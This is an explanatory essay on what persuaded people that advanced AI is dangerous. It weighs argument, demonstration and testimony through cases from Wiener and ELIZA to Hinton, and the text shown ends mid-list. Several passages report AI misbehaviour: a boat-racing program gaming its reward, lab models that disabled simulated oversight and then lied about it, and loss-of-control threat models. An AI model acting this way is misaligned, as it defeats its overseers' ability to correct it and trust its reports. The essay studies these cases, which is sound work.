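# Argument or demonstration: what convinced people that advanced AI is dangerous

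## What it means to be convinced by an argument or by a demonstration

Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* warned that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped to found modern machine learning, read a preprint and carried on with his research. He recounts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he changed course only in 2023, after ChatGPT (the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022) and the stronger GPT-4 convinced him that such machines might be years away rather than decades or centuries.

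The worry is much older than the book or the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, names Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, among those who raised it. Experts still disagree. Some think human extinction is a plausible result of losing control of AI. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

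Some people who worry about advanced AI report that a book, a conversation or their own reasoning persuaded them, often years before any machine could do much. Others report that they were persuaded by seeing what a machine did. The difference matters to outsiders, who have more reason to follow experts who changed their minds because of new facts than experts who were merely startled by a machine.

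### Conversion, argument, demonstration, testimony

Concern about advanced AI here means the belief that AI at least as capable as people could cause a catastrophe, and that this risk deserves action now. The need for action is an essential part of the definition. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the probability at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate could side with either man, but only Szilard's attitude counts as concern in the sense used here.

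A conversion is a reported change from little or no concern about the dangers of advanced AI to serious concern. A homeowner who never thought about her roof and is now calling roofers for quotes has gone through the same kind of change on a small scale.

Suppose a homeowner starts to worry about her roof because she remembers that it is thirty years old and that roofs of its type last about twenty-five. She has not inspected it. She is relying on an argument, which combines things she already knew or could have looked up. A conversion to concern about AI is argument-driven when reasoning, reading or conversation prompted it, with no new observation of an AI system.

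A person's conversion to the view that advanced AI is dangerous is demonstration-driven when something they observed prompted it, such as what a system could do or did. Water coming through the bedroom ceiling is a demonstration in the same sense, because the homeowner can see that there is a leak.

Or a roofer told her the roof would not last the winter. He gave no reasons and she saw no damage, so her evidence is that someone who knows roofs believes this one is failing. This is testimony, evidence that consists of what other people, such as experts, say they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says he has got a puppy. His record may be a good reason to believe him, and you can also go to his house and look. Nobody can check a claim about machines that do not exist yet by going to look at them.

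Real cases are harder to classify than the roof example. Someone who talks with a worried colleague hears her reasons, which are an argument, and also learns that an intelligent person is worried, which is testimony. He may not know which of the two convinced him. Because he has observed no AI system, his change of mind counts as argument-driven, but some of it may be deference.

### The two premises

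The case for concern needs two premises. The timing premise is that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, will arrive soon enough to matter now. The control premise is that such AI may escape human control with catastrophic results. Uncontrollable AI would not be an urgent problem if it were four centuries away. AI that arrived in five years but reliably did what its owners wanted would raise other problems, such as misuse, but not loss of control.

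Longer versions of the argument divide in much the same place. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it.
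3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with very large effects.
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The first of these premises is about timing, and the third, fourth and fifth are about control. Carlsmith says the main arguments don't depend on when the systems arrive, so the control premises could be true even if the timing premise is false.

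A demonstration can support one premise without supporting the other. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program settled into driving in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. It followed the literal instruction at the expense of the intended one, which is modest evidence about control, but the system was too feeble to suggest that human-level AI is near. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on Bengio. It changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, while his view that nobody knows how to make such AI controllable came from reading he did afterwards.

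The premises overlap in places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: AI has the capabilities to undermine control, has a propensity to use them that way, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. A model that plans better than its predecessors is a sign that human-level AI is closer, and it also has more of the capabilities in the first condition. Some laboratory results bear on control more directly. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But that instruction makes it hard to know what the models would have done without it.

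Observation has played a rather small part in convincing some of the most worried people of the control premise. Hadshar and colleagues interviewed six researchers working on existential risk from AI, and several said that empirical evidence made up only a small part of their reasons. One estimated that their reasons were 60% conceptual argument and 40% examples, but admitted this was an arbitrary guess. The sample was tiny and contained no sceptics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that participants who had never heard of certain ideas from the safety literature were notably less concerned and more likely to regard AI as a controllable tool. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals would give a machine the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The correlation doesn't show whether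 the arguments persuade people who encounter them or whether people who are already worried seek them out.

### What a demonstration may show

People who say that something they saw convinced them have not all seen the same sort of thing.

People convinced by a demonstration may have seen what an AI system can do, as with GPT-4 or the boat in CoastRunners. This kind of demonstration is the closest to the subject, but drawing conclusions from it about future systems still requires an argument. For example, a fluent chatbot supports the timing premise only if one assumes that fluency is a step toward human-level AI.

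They may instead have seen how people react to a machine. ELIZA, a conversation program of the 1960s, mostly turned its users' own statements back into questions, yet some users confided in it. This shows how readily people credit a machine with understanding, though it is almost no evidence about machine intelligence. That readiness bears on the control premise because people who trust a machine too easily will watch it less closely.

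People may also be convinced by what happened with another technology. The atomic bomb showed that physicists could turn a speculative idea into a means of mass killing within a few years. If the bomb first led someone to worry about AI, that counts as being convinced by a demonstration, because an observed event prompted the change, even though the event didn't involve AI. This kind of demonstration depends on argument more than the others do, because someone has to make the case that AI resembles nuclear physics in the relevant respect. Bengio points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were science fiction before they were real. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses an idea because it sounds like science fiction, but it gives no reason to expect any particular idea to come true, since much science fiction never has.

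### Credence and update

Belief comes in degrees. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. An update is a change of credence after new evidence or new reasoning. The homeowner who does the sum about her roof has updated through reasoning alone.

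On this view, evidence matters to the extent that it should raise or lower a credence. A confirmed prediction should raise credence in a theory a lot if the result was surprising, but only a little if everyone already expected it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the Sun deflects light, and expeditions to observe the eclipse of 29 May 1919 found the effect. Physicists had not expected it, so it counted heavily in the theory's favour.

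Carlsmith, for example, raised his estimate of the risk from AI. In April 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind he describes by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, he put it above 10%.

A single total like this doesn't show which premise's probability changed. Imagine someone who gives the timing premise a 20% chance and, if it is true, the control premise a 10% chance. She therefore puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%. A new chatbot then leads her to raise the first figure to 80%, and the total becomes 8%. She looks four times as worried about machines escaping control, but her opinion of how controllable they are hasn't changed. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio also multiplies separate probabilities to get an overall risk, which at least lets a critic see which factor to dispute.

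### The limits of first-person accounts

Much of what anyone knows about conversions comes from the converts, and there are good reasons not to take their accounts at face value.

People can be wrong about what convinced them. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviews many psychological experiments and proposes that people explain their own judgements by applying a theory of what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by observing the actual cause. Their explanation is right when the true cause was both conspicuous and plausible. In one of the experiments reviewed, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one.

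*From Primary to Presidency*, which followed 602 United States citizens through the 2016 presidential election, found a similar effect outside the laboratory. People's present attitudes strongly influenced how they remembered their past ones. PsyPost quotes participants who said they felt the same as before, although their ratings of Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton had moved by more than 30 points.

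Sociologists of religion have described a different distortion. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, drew on the talk of converts to a Buddhist movement and counted "biographical reconstruction" among the marks of a convert, meaning that new believers reconstruct their past to fit the new outlook. McKinnon asks how a story told in the light of the new belief can explain how that belief came about. Warburg, in *Theorising Conversion*, adds that observers rarely record a conversion while it is happening, so most of the data are retrospective. The parallel with concern about AI lies in what people remember and how they tell it, and does not imply that the concern is a religion.

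Voters who changed did not notice that they had, while converts may make the break sharper than it was. For AI, these errors probably make demonstrations look more influential than they were. The release of ChatGPT is a conspicuous, dated and plausible cause, which people report correctly when it was the cause but would also name when it was not. Ten years of half-remembered articles and lunchtime arguments are harder to recount, so somebody whose worry grew that way may never think of it as a conversion, or may attribute it to ChatGPT.

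Journalists' accounts can differ from a person's own. TIME describes Bengio's first response to ChatGPT as "visceral", but he writes that he first looked for its failures and grew impressed over the next month or two. In both accounts the full adjustment took months, so that is the more reliable fact. He also rejects a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

Public statements also lag behind private belief. Bengio describes how painful it is for a researcher to consider that their career's work may have been destructive, and how tempting it is to dismiss the idea. An open letter or a resignation is therefore evidence only that the belief had formed by that date. Some people may have been worried before 2022 and spoken up afterwards because the subject had become respectable. In their case the demonstration changed what they could say in public, and a historian who relies on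 the dates of public statements will mistake that for a change of mind.

First-person accounts can show that a demonstration was enough to convince some people, but not how often it is enough, because people who saw the same thing and did not change their minds rarely write about it. If a hundred researchers try a chatbot and five of them become alarmed, readers get five accounts of alarm and hardly any from the other ninety-five. Yann LeCun is an exception because he is famous enough for journalists to ask him. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and, as Fortune (2026) reports, he has said that he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks to humanity. All three had the same evidence, but only Bengio and Hinton changed their minds.

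### What it takes to track the evidence

Here, a change of mind "tracks the evidence" when it goes in the right direction, by the right amount and at the right time, and would have gone the other way if the evidence had been different.

A system that performs much better than a person expected should raise that person's credence in the timing premise, and one that performs much worse should lower it. It is harder to judge how much their credence should change, because that depends on how surprising the result was and which premise it bears on. The homeowner with the wet ceiling has learnt that her roof leaks. If she concludes that the foundations are sinking, she was right to update but went much too far. A person who watches a chatbot write a good essay and becomes certain that AI will escape control has made a similar mistake, unless they already had an argument connecting the two.

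The right time to be convinced by a demonstration is soon after it happens, but for an argument it is when the person understands it, which nobody else can see. Suppose two researchers follow the case for the control premise in 2019 and become alarmed in 2023. The first was not alarmed in 2019 because she thought human-level AI was a century away, and she responded promptly when that estimate shortened sharply. The second had no good answer to the case in 2019 but put it out of his mind, and he became alarmed four years late because everybody else had. The two might publish nearly identical accounts of how they became alarmed.

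The last condition is that different evidence would have affected the person's view differently. For example, someone now alarmed about AI would have become less alarmed if GPT-4 had turned out no better than the model before it. Some philosophers apply a similar condition to testimony: a listener may believe what she hears only if she stays alert to signs that it is false and would have noticed them. A person who counts every AI success as proof of danger and every failure as proof of hidden danger does not meet the condition, and neither does a sceptic whom no result could persuade. Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 to check, but a record of becoming both more and less worried is some evidence that a person meets it. Bengio has such a record. He told Fortune that three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to fix the problem, and that he has since become more optimistic.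 He became more optimistic through a line of thinking rather than because of a single breakthrough.

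## What convinced people before large language models: the atomic bomb, ELIZA, conversations and books

Before large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, no machine came close to doing most intellectual work, so nobody could watch one do it and be convinced that AI was dangerous. Some of the people who worried started from an event, and others from a chain of reasoning, a book or, in one case, a conversation in a hotel bar.

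### Wiener, the bomb and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He refused because the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown him that providing scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act", and that scientists who work on weapons end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust with it.

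Wiener published this letter about a year and a half after the bombings, so he had little time to misremember his reasons. But the letter is about missiles, and he did not mention thinking machines or even automatic factories in it.

Wiener's worry about machines predated the atomic bomb. In his autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), he dates it to the autumn of 1944. He had noticed that a fast computer running a programmed sequence of operations was just what an automatic factory needed, and he concluded that such factories could not be far off. If they were introduced haphazardly, they might bring "the greatest period of unemployment we have yet seen". He reached this view by reasoning about a technology he knew well, without being prompted by a new machine.

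The bombing of Hiroshima made Wiener's concern about the machines urgent, but it hardly changed his view of what they could do. He considered suppressing his own work, but decided that other people would soon have the same ideas and resolved to publicise the dangers as widely as he could. He went to trade union officials first and later to managers.

The autobiography came out eleven years after Hiroshima, and parts of it look rearranged. Wiener tells the story of the missile letter first and then writes that such experiences "were nothing to" what he went through when the bomb fell, although he gave the bombing as his reason in the letter. He also claims that he saw the whole pattern of the later witch hunts that very day, which seems unlikely. His claim that he worried about automation early has better support, because he had made it before the autobiography. In the introduction to his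 book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the social importance of the new machines had occurred to him long before Nagasaki. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* gives the same order of events, with the nuclear attacks confirming a belief that had been growing in him for years.

The problems of unemployment and missiles come from how people use machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, Wiener argued that people might lose control of the machines themselves. Many people at the time dismissed this danger, arguing that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Wiener gave a checkers-playing program as a counterexample.

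The simplest game-playing program of the time scored each possible move by multiplying factors like pieces gained and freedom of movement by fixed weights and adding up the results. It then played the move with the highest score. A learning program also paused now and then to review earlier games, work out which weights would have best fitted the won games, and play on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program was markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it.

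He argued that the designer of a learning machine no longer understands many of the stages by which it reaches its decisions. The machine also works much faster than people do, so they may not understand what it is doing until it is too late to intervene. The outcome therefore depends on whether the purpose they gave the machine was the one they really wanted, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learnt that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack could win on points at the cost of national survival.

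Wiener stated most of the control premise 62 years before ChatGPT, and a demonstration of an AI system modestly supports one of the steps. He wrote that these programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, but the programmer had lost only the ability to predict the program and beat it, and could still switch it off. Wiener acknowledged that the program was clumsy at finishing off an opponent and that chess programs were only fair amateurs. He expected the brain to remain better at some level of thinking for a long time. He gave no date for human-level AI, so he was not asserting the timing premise.

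The checkers program doesn't seem to have been what convinced Wiener either, since he had already compared machines to literal-minded magic in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He made the comparison again in the 1960 article, using *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Another argument in the article doesn't depend on computers. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought no slave could be fully both. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and thought the philosopher must often have ended up running his master's affairs.

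### Weizenbaum and the people who confided in ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes the program clearly enough that a patient reader could carry out its steps by hand.

The user typed a sentence, and the program scanned it for keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 of them. Each keyword had a rank, and the highest-ranking one determined the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" could be keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word usually mean somebody in particular, so the program would reply with a question about whom the user had in mind.

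Each keyword had templates attached. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". One template matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", which cut the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule dropped the first part and put the third into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you". The program only copied the word "hate", so it would have built the reply the same way if the user had typed "envy" or a word that doesn't exist.

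A few tricks kept the conversation going. The program worked through all the replies attached to a template before it repeated one. When it found no keyword, it could print a remark like "Please go on". If the user had earlier typed a sentence containing "my", the program could also return to it with a reply that began "Earlier you said your".

Weizenbaum made the program talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking and reads understanding into the reply.

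Weizenbaum does not sound alarmed in his 1966 paper. He opened it by observing that once someone explains a program of this kind, "its magic crumbles away", and said he wanted to bring that about. He reported that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and noted that people were increasingly making important decisions based on computer output. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of credible judgement. "A certain danger lurks there," Weizenbaum wrote. He then discussed improvements, and hoped that a later version would learn from the people it talked to and become a useful conversational partner.

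Joseph Weizenbaum described his alarm at people's reactions to ELIZA in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published in 1976, about ten years after the events. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on the book, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting a computer to understand language. In the best-known anecdote, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with the program. A *New Yorker* article reposted by Magzter adds that three psychiatrists wrote in a medical journal in 1966 that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*, a short web article about the book, quotes Weizenbaum's summary that brief exposure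 to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Later accounts have simplified the story. The *New Yorker* article says Weizenbaum made ELIZA as satire and doubted from the start that computers could simulate meaningful human interaction, which is hard to reconcile with the hopes he expressed in 1966. It seems more likely that he noticed something odd at the time, thought it worth a sentence or two, and became more troubled by it over the following decade. The introduction to an interview with him, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), says the reaction to ELIZA moved him to write the book, though it may not have been the only reason. Another set of slides, University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, picks out his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral objections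 were not enough, so they proposed scattering landmines as a technical alternative. The story reflects the same complaint, that people were letting technical reasoning replace moral judgement, even though it doesn't involve chatbots.

According to the same slides, Weizenbaum attacked the use of AI in some situations, not the possibility of AI. By the definition used here, he was not a convert to concern about advanced AI, because he did not predict that machines as capable as people would cause a catastrophe. He worried that people would hand decisions to machines that understood nothing, and he had seen this begin.

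A similar scene made another observer hopeful. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes a demonstration for a visiting computer scientist named Yershov. When the program asked about his family, he told it his intimate worries about his wife and children, although he knew it was a machine. Pamela McCorduck, who later wrote a history of AI, watched and concluded that a human mind had connected with an artificial one. Weizenbaum would have said that only Yershov had a mind and that the program was fooling him. The way ELIZA worked supports Weizenbaum's view, but nobody could have settled the question by watching Yershov type.

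### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, reached his view of advanced AI without any event that he thought worth mentioning. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), often dated 1965, is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
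2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

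The third step follows from the first two almost by definition. The fourth needs an assumption about how quickly the work gets harder, although Good thought it followed "unquestionably". Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor 50% more capable than itself. After ten generations the machines are about 58 times as capable as the first. Now suppose that improvements become harder to find, so that the first gain is 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. Every generation still designs a better one, but capability never exceeds about 2.4 times the starting level. Both cases are consistent with Good's first three steps, so nobody can work out which is right by logic alone.

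Even if Good's argument works, it doesn't establish either of the two premises in the case for concern. The timing premise is about when human-level AI arrives, and the argument starts only after that. It bears on the control premise because an intelligence explosion would leave people very little time to correct a mistake. But Good doesn't argue about whether the machine would stay under control in the first place. He only makes it a condition, with the word "provided".

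Good himself drew a hopeful conclusion. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His argument has probably alarmed more people about AI than any other, but he first published it as part of a case for building such a machine soon. Good's note on the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, traces it to conference talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and a first draft in April 1963, before ELIZA existed.

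Good reportedly changed his mind. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat quotes an autobiographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, more than thirty years after the paper. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Most people know of the note only through Barrat.

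Good replaced one word and left the five steps as they were. He had stopped believing in the proviso, and the reason he gave was about governments and companies, not anything a computer had done. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that catalogues failed forecasts, quotes his prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. By 1998 the prediction had two years left and was plainly going to fail. That should have made him less confident that such machines were close, but it gave him no reason to think that people would control them, so his growing pessimism was consistent with the failed forecast. Good also thought about how to stay open to evidence. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* says that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because if he had started from zero, no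 observation could have changed his mind.

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in the 1990s, based his argument on hardware trends. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, until one atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand contains roughly a trillion trillion atoms. He concluded that people would be able to build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that a war over whether to build them could kill billions later in the century. The calculation is a fair estimate of how much memory physics allows, but a very large memory is not intelligent, and commercial memory did not reach one atom per bit by 2020. His argument about timing depended on the trend continuing, and the trend did not support his prediction of war.

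### Joy, Yudkowsky and Tallinn: conversations and reading

In his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dates his unease to the day he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

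Joy had heard such talk before and had always dismissed it as science fiction, but this time it came from someone he respected. The conversation was therefore partly argument and partly testimony, and Joy's wording suggests that the testimony mattered a good deal. Searle's objection didn't bear on the danger, because a machine that can plan better than people is a threat to them whether or not it is conscious.

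Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs and injured many more. Joy had good reason to dismiss Kaczynski's opinions but still saw some merit in the reasoning, so at least this part of his worry came from the argument alone.

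Joy went on to read other work, including some by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Joy had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics, which would build circuits out of individual molecules, persuaded him that it could continue. By 2030, he thought, people might mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the ones then on their desks. This was some evidence about the timing premise, though it concerned hardware rather than any AI system. He also put the question to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who thought that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, but this did not reassure Joy. He published about eighteen months after the meeting in the bar, which is quick compared with most converts, and by then his fears had spread to genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

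Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started out further from the view that advanced AI is dangerous. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. His 2008 series of blog posts, including *My Naturalistic Awakening* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes how he gave up this assumption.

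By his account, he changed his mind while working out how to give an AI good values, and no machine prompted the change. He had started this work as a fallback in case there was no objective morality for an AI to discover, and the more he did, the less he believed in the original plan. He had pictured an AI as a kind of person who would notice if its goals were stupid, but he came to see it as a process that steers the world towards whatever target its design specifies. Making such a process more powerful makes it better at hitting the target but does not improve the target. If that is right, high intelligence gives no protection against bad goals, and the institute he had founded was trying to build something that could kill everyone.

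Yudkowsky wrote these posts five to eight years after the events, when he had become the best-known advocate of the view they explain, so he might have made the story neater than it was. But his older writings survive and can be compared with the posts. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already treats good behaviour as something that designers would have to build in, which fits the dates he gives later. His account is also more credible because changing his mind meant admitting that his main project was dangerous. His argument showed that the danger was possible, but he needed further arguments to show that it was likely, since a critic can grant that a powerful machine could have any goal and still doubt that the machines people actually build would end up with lethal ones.

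Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, got his concern from Yudkowsky, whose writing he came across in the late 2000s. He was impressed and arranged to meet him. The control premise persuaded Tallinn, particularly the idea that software able to improve itself might not stay within the limits its programmers had intended. He has told the story mostly in talks and interviews given years afterwards, but there is earlier evidence of his views from the philosopher Huw Price, who shared a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011. Price recalled in a 2013 essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, that Tallinn thought he was more likely to die in an AI-related accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that somebody so close to the software industry thought this, and the two helped set up a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012.

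That taxi ride shows how concern spread at the time. Good's paper influenced the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who quoted it in a widely read essay of 1993. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager, Tallinn read Yudkowsky, and Price met Tallinn. Tallinn, a programmer, and Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, therefore did not reach the same view independently, though their agreement might have impressed an outsider around 2012. Their agreement was still some evidence for the argument, because each new convert might have found a flaw that Good and Yudkowsky had missed, but it was much weaker evidence than if several people had found the same danger independently.

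### The readers of *Superintelligence*

In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long, careful book about what might happen if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves. It draws on Good and Yudkowsky. In August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and said that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015, Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was concerned about superintelligence, and he recommended the book that spring. Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI later that year, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

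There is little evidence that the book converted them. Musk had said on television in June, before the book came out, that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on what they were doing. Gates said on Reddit that he agreed with Musk. Altman recommended the book but didn't say what he had believed before he read it. Stephen Hawking, whom people often group with them, signed a newspaper article in May about the dangers of AI, so the book cannot have been what first convinced him.

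These statements are less vulnerable to faulty memory than Wiener's memoir or Yudkowsky's posts, because they were written within weeks of reading the book. But a tweet is poor evidence that the book changed someone's mind, because it doesn't show what they thought before. The book probably gave people who were already uneasy a respectable source to cite. It also gave the public a large amount of testimony, since far more people heard that Musk and Gates were worried than read several hundred pages of philosophy to find out why.

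### How far the bomb and ELIZA reach

The early converts are usually thought to have been persuaded by argument, because there was nothing yet to observe. That fits Good, Yudkowsky and Tallinn, and also Joy if news about molecular electronics doesn't count as observing an AI system. Wiener and Weizenbaum are harder to place, because real events moved them. Wiener saw from the atomic bomb what governments do with science, and Weizenbaum saw from ELIZA how people treat a machine that talks. Neither event demonstrated machine intelligence, so both bear on advanced AI only by analogy, and for some purposes one analogy is better than the other.

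The analogy between AI and the bomb is strong where it concerns institutions. In his autobiography, Wiener observed that the officials in charge of the bomb had personal reasons to want it used, because they had spent billions of dollars and would one day have to justify the expense to Congress. He also thought that once one country had shown that such a weapon worked, its rivals were bound to build their own. Neither point depends on nuclear physics, and any expensive technology that gives its owner an advantage, including AI, will create similar pressures. When Good lost faith in his proviso in 1998, he blamed the same kind of competition between nations.

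The analogy is weaker as a guide to timing. The bomb took only a few years to build, but physicists had already observed the fission of uranium and could estimate what a chain reaction would require. Nobody in 1945, or in 1998, had a comparable calculation for human-level AI. The analogy also doesn't help with the central question of whether a machine might escape its makers' control, because a bomb has no goals and doesn't learn. All the danger comes from the people who hold it, which is why Wiener needed the checkers program and the monkey's paw to discuss machines that might act against their owners' wishes.

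ELIZA is a closer analogy to advanced AI. Weizenbaum saw people trust a program that understood nothing, so people will probably also trust a program that performs much better. This is not certain, because the users of 1966 had never met anything like ELIZA, and people might grow warier with practice. Weizenbaum's evidence was also thin by the standards of an experiment, since he wrote of "some subjects" without saying how many there were or how many people used the program. Still, his observation about people, and so about how well they will supervise machines, has applied to later programs with very little change. ELIZA does not support the timing premise, because its ability to hold a conversation came from about 50 keywords and the goodwill of the person typing.

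## What convinced people after ChatGPT: their own accounts

If someone had typed a joke into ELIZA, the program would have looked for a keyword and turned the joke into a question. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google published some jokes that its language model PaLM had explained. In one, Google hires an eloquent whale for its computer chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that a pod can be a group of whales or a group of chips.

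### Hinton: a joke, and an argument about copies

Geoffrey Hinton worked for fifty years on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and told journalists that AI might wipe out humanity. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says it "shocked" him that the language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that this "might just be a much better form of intelligence".

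People can explain jokes too, so PaLM's ability to explain one doesn't by itself show that its intelligence is better than theirs. Hinton got that idea from his research into how to run neural networks on much less electricity.

Digital chips use a lot of energy to ensure that two chips of the same design running the same program get exactly the same result. An analog chip could represent a number as a voltage and leave the multiplication to the physics of the circuit, which takes far less energy. The brain does something similar on about 30 watts. But no two analog chips are quite alike, so a network trained on one would come to depend on that chip's quirks, and its connection strengths would be useless on another. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a December 2022 paper, because the network's knowledge dies with its hardware.

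To pass the knowledge on, a second chip would have to learn to imitate the first one's answers, much as a student learns from a teacher. Digital networks have a quicker way:

1. Engineers make a thousand identical copies of a network.
2. Each copy reads different material and works out how its connection strengths should change.
3. The engineers average those changes and apply the result to every copy.
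4. Every copy has now learnt from everything that any of them read.

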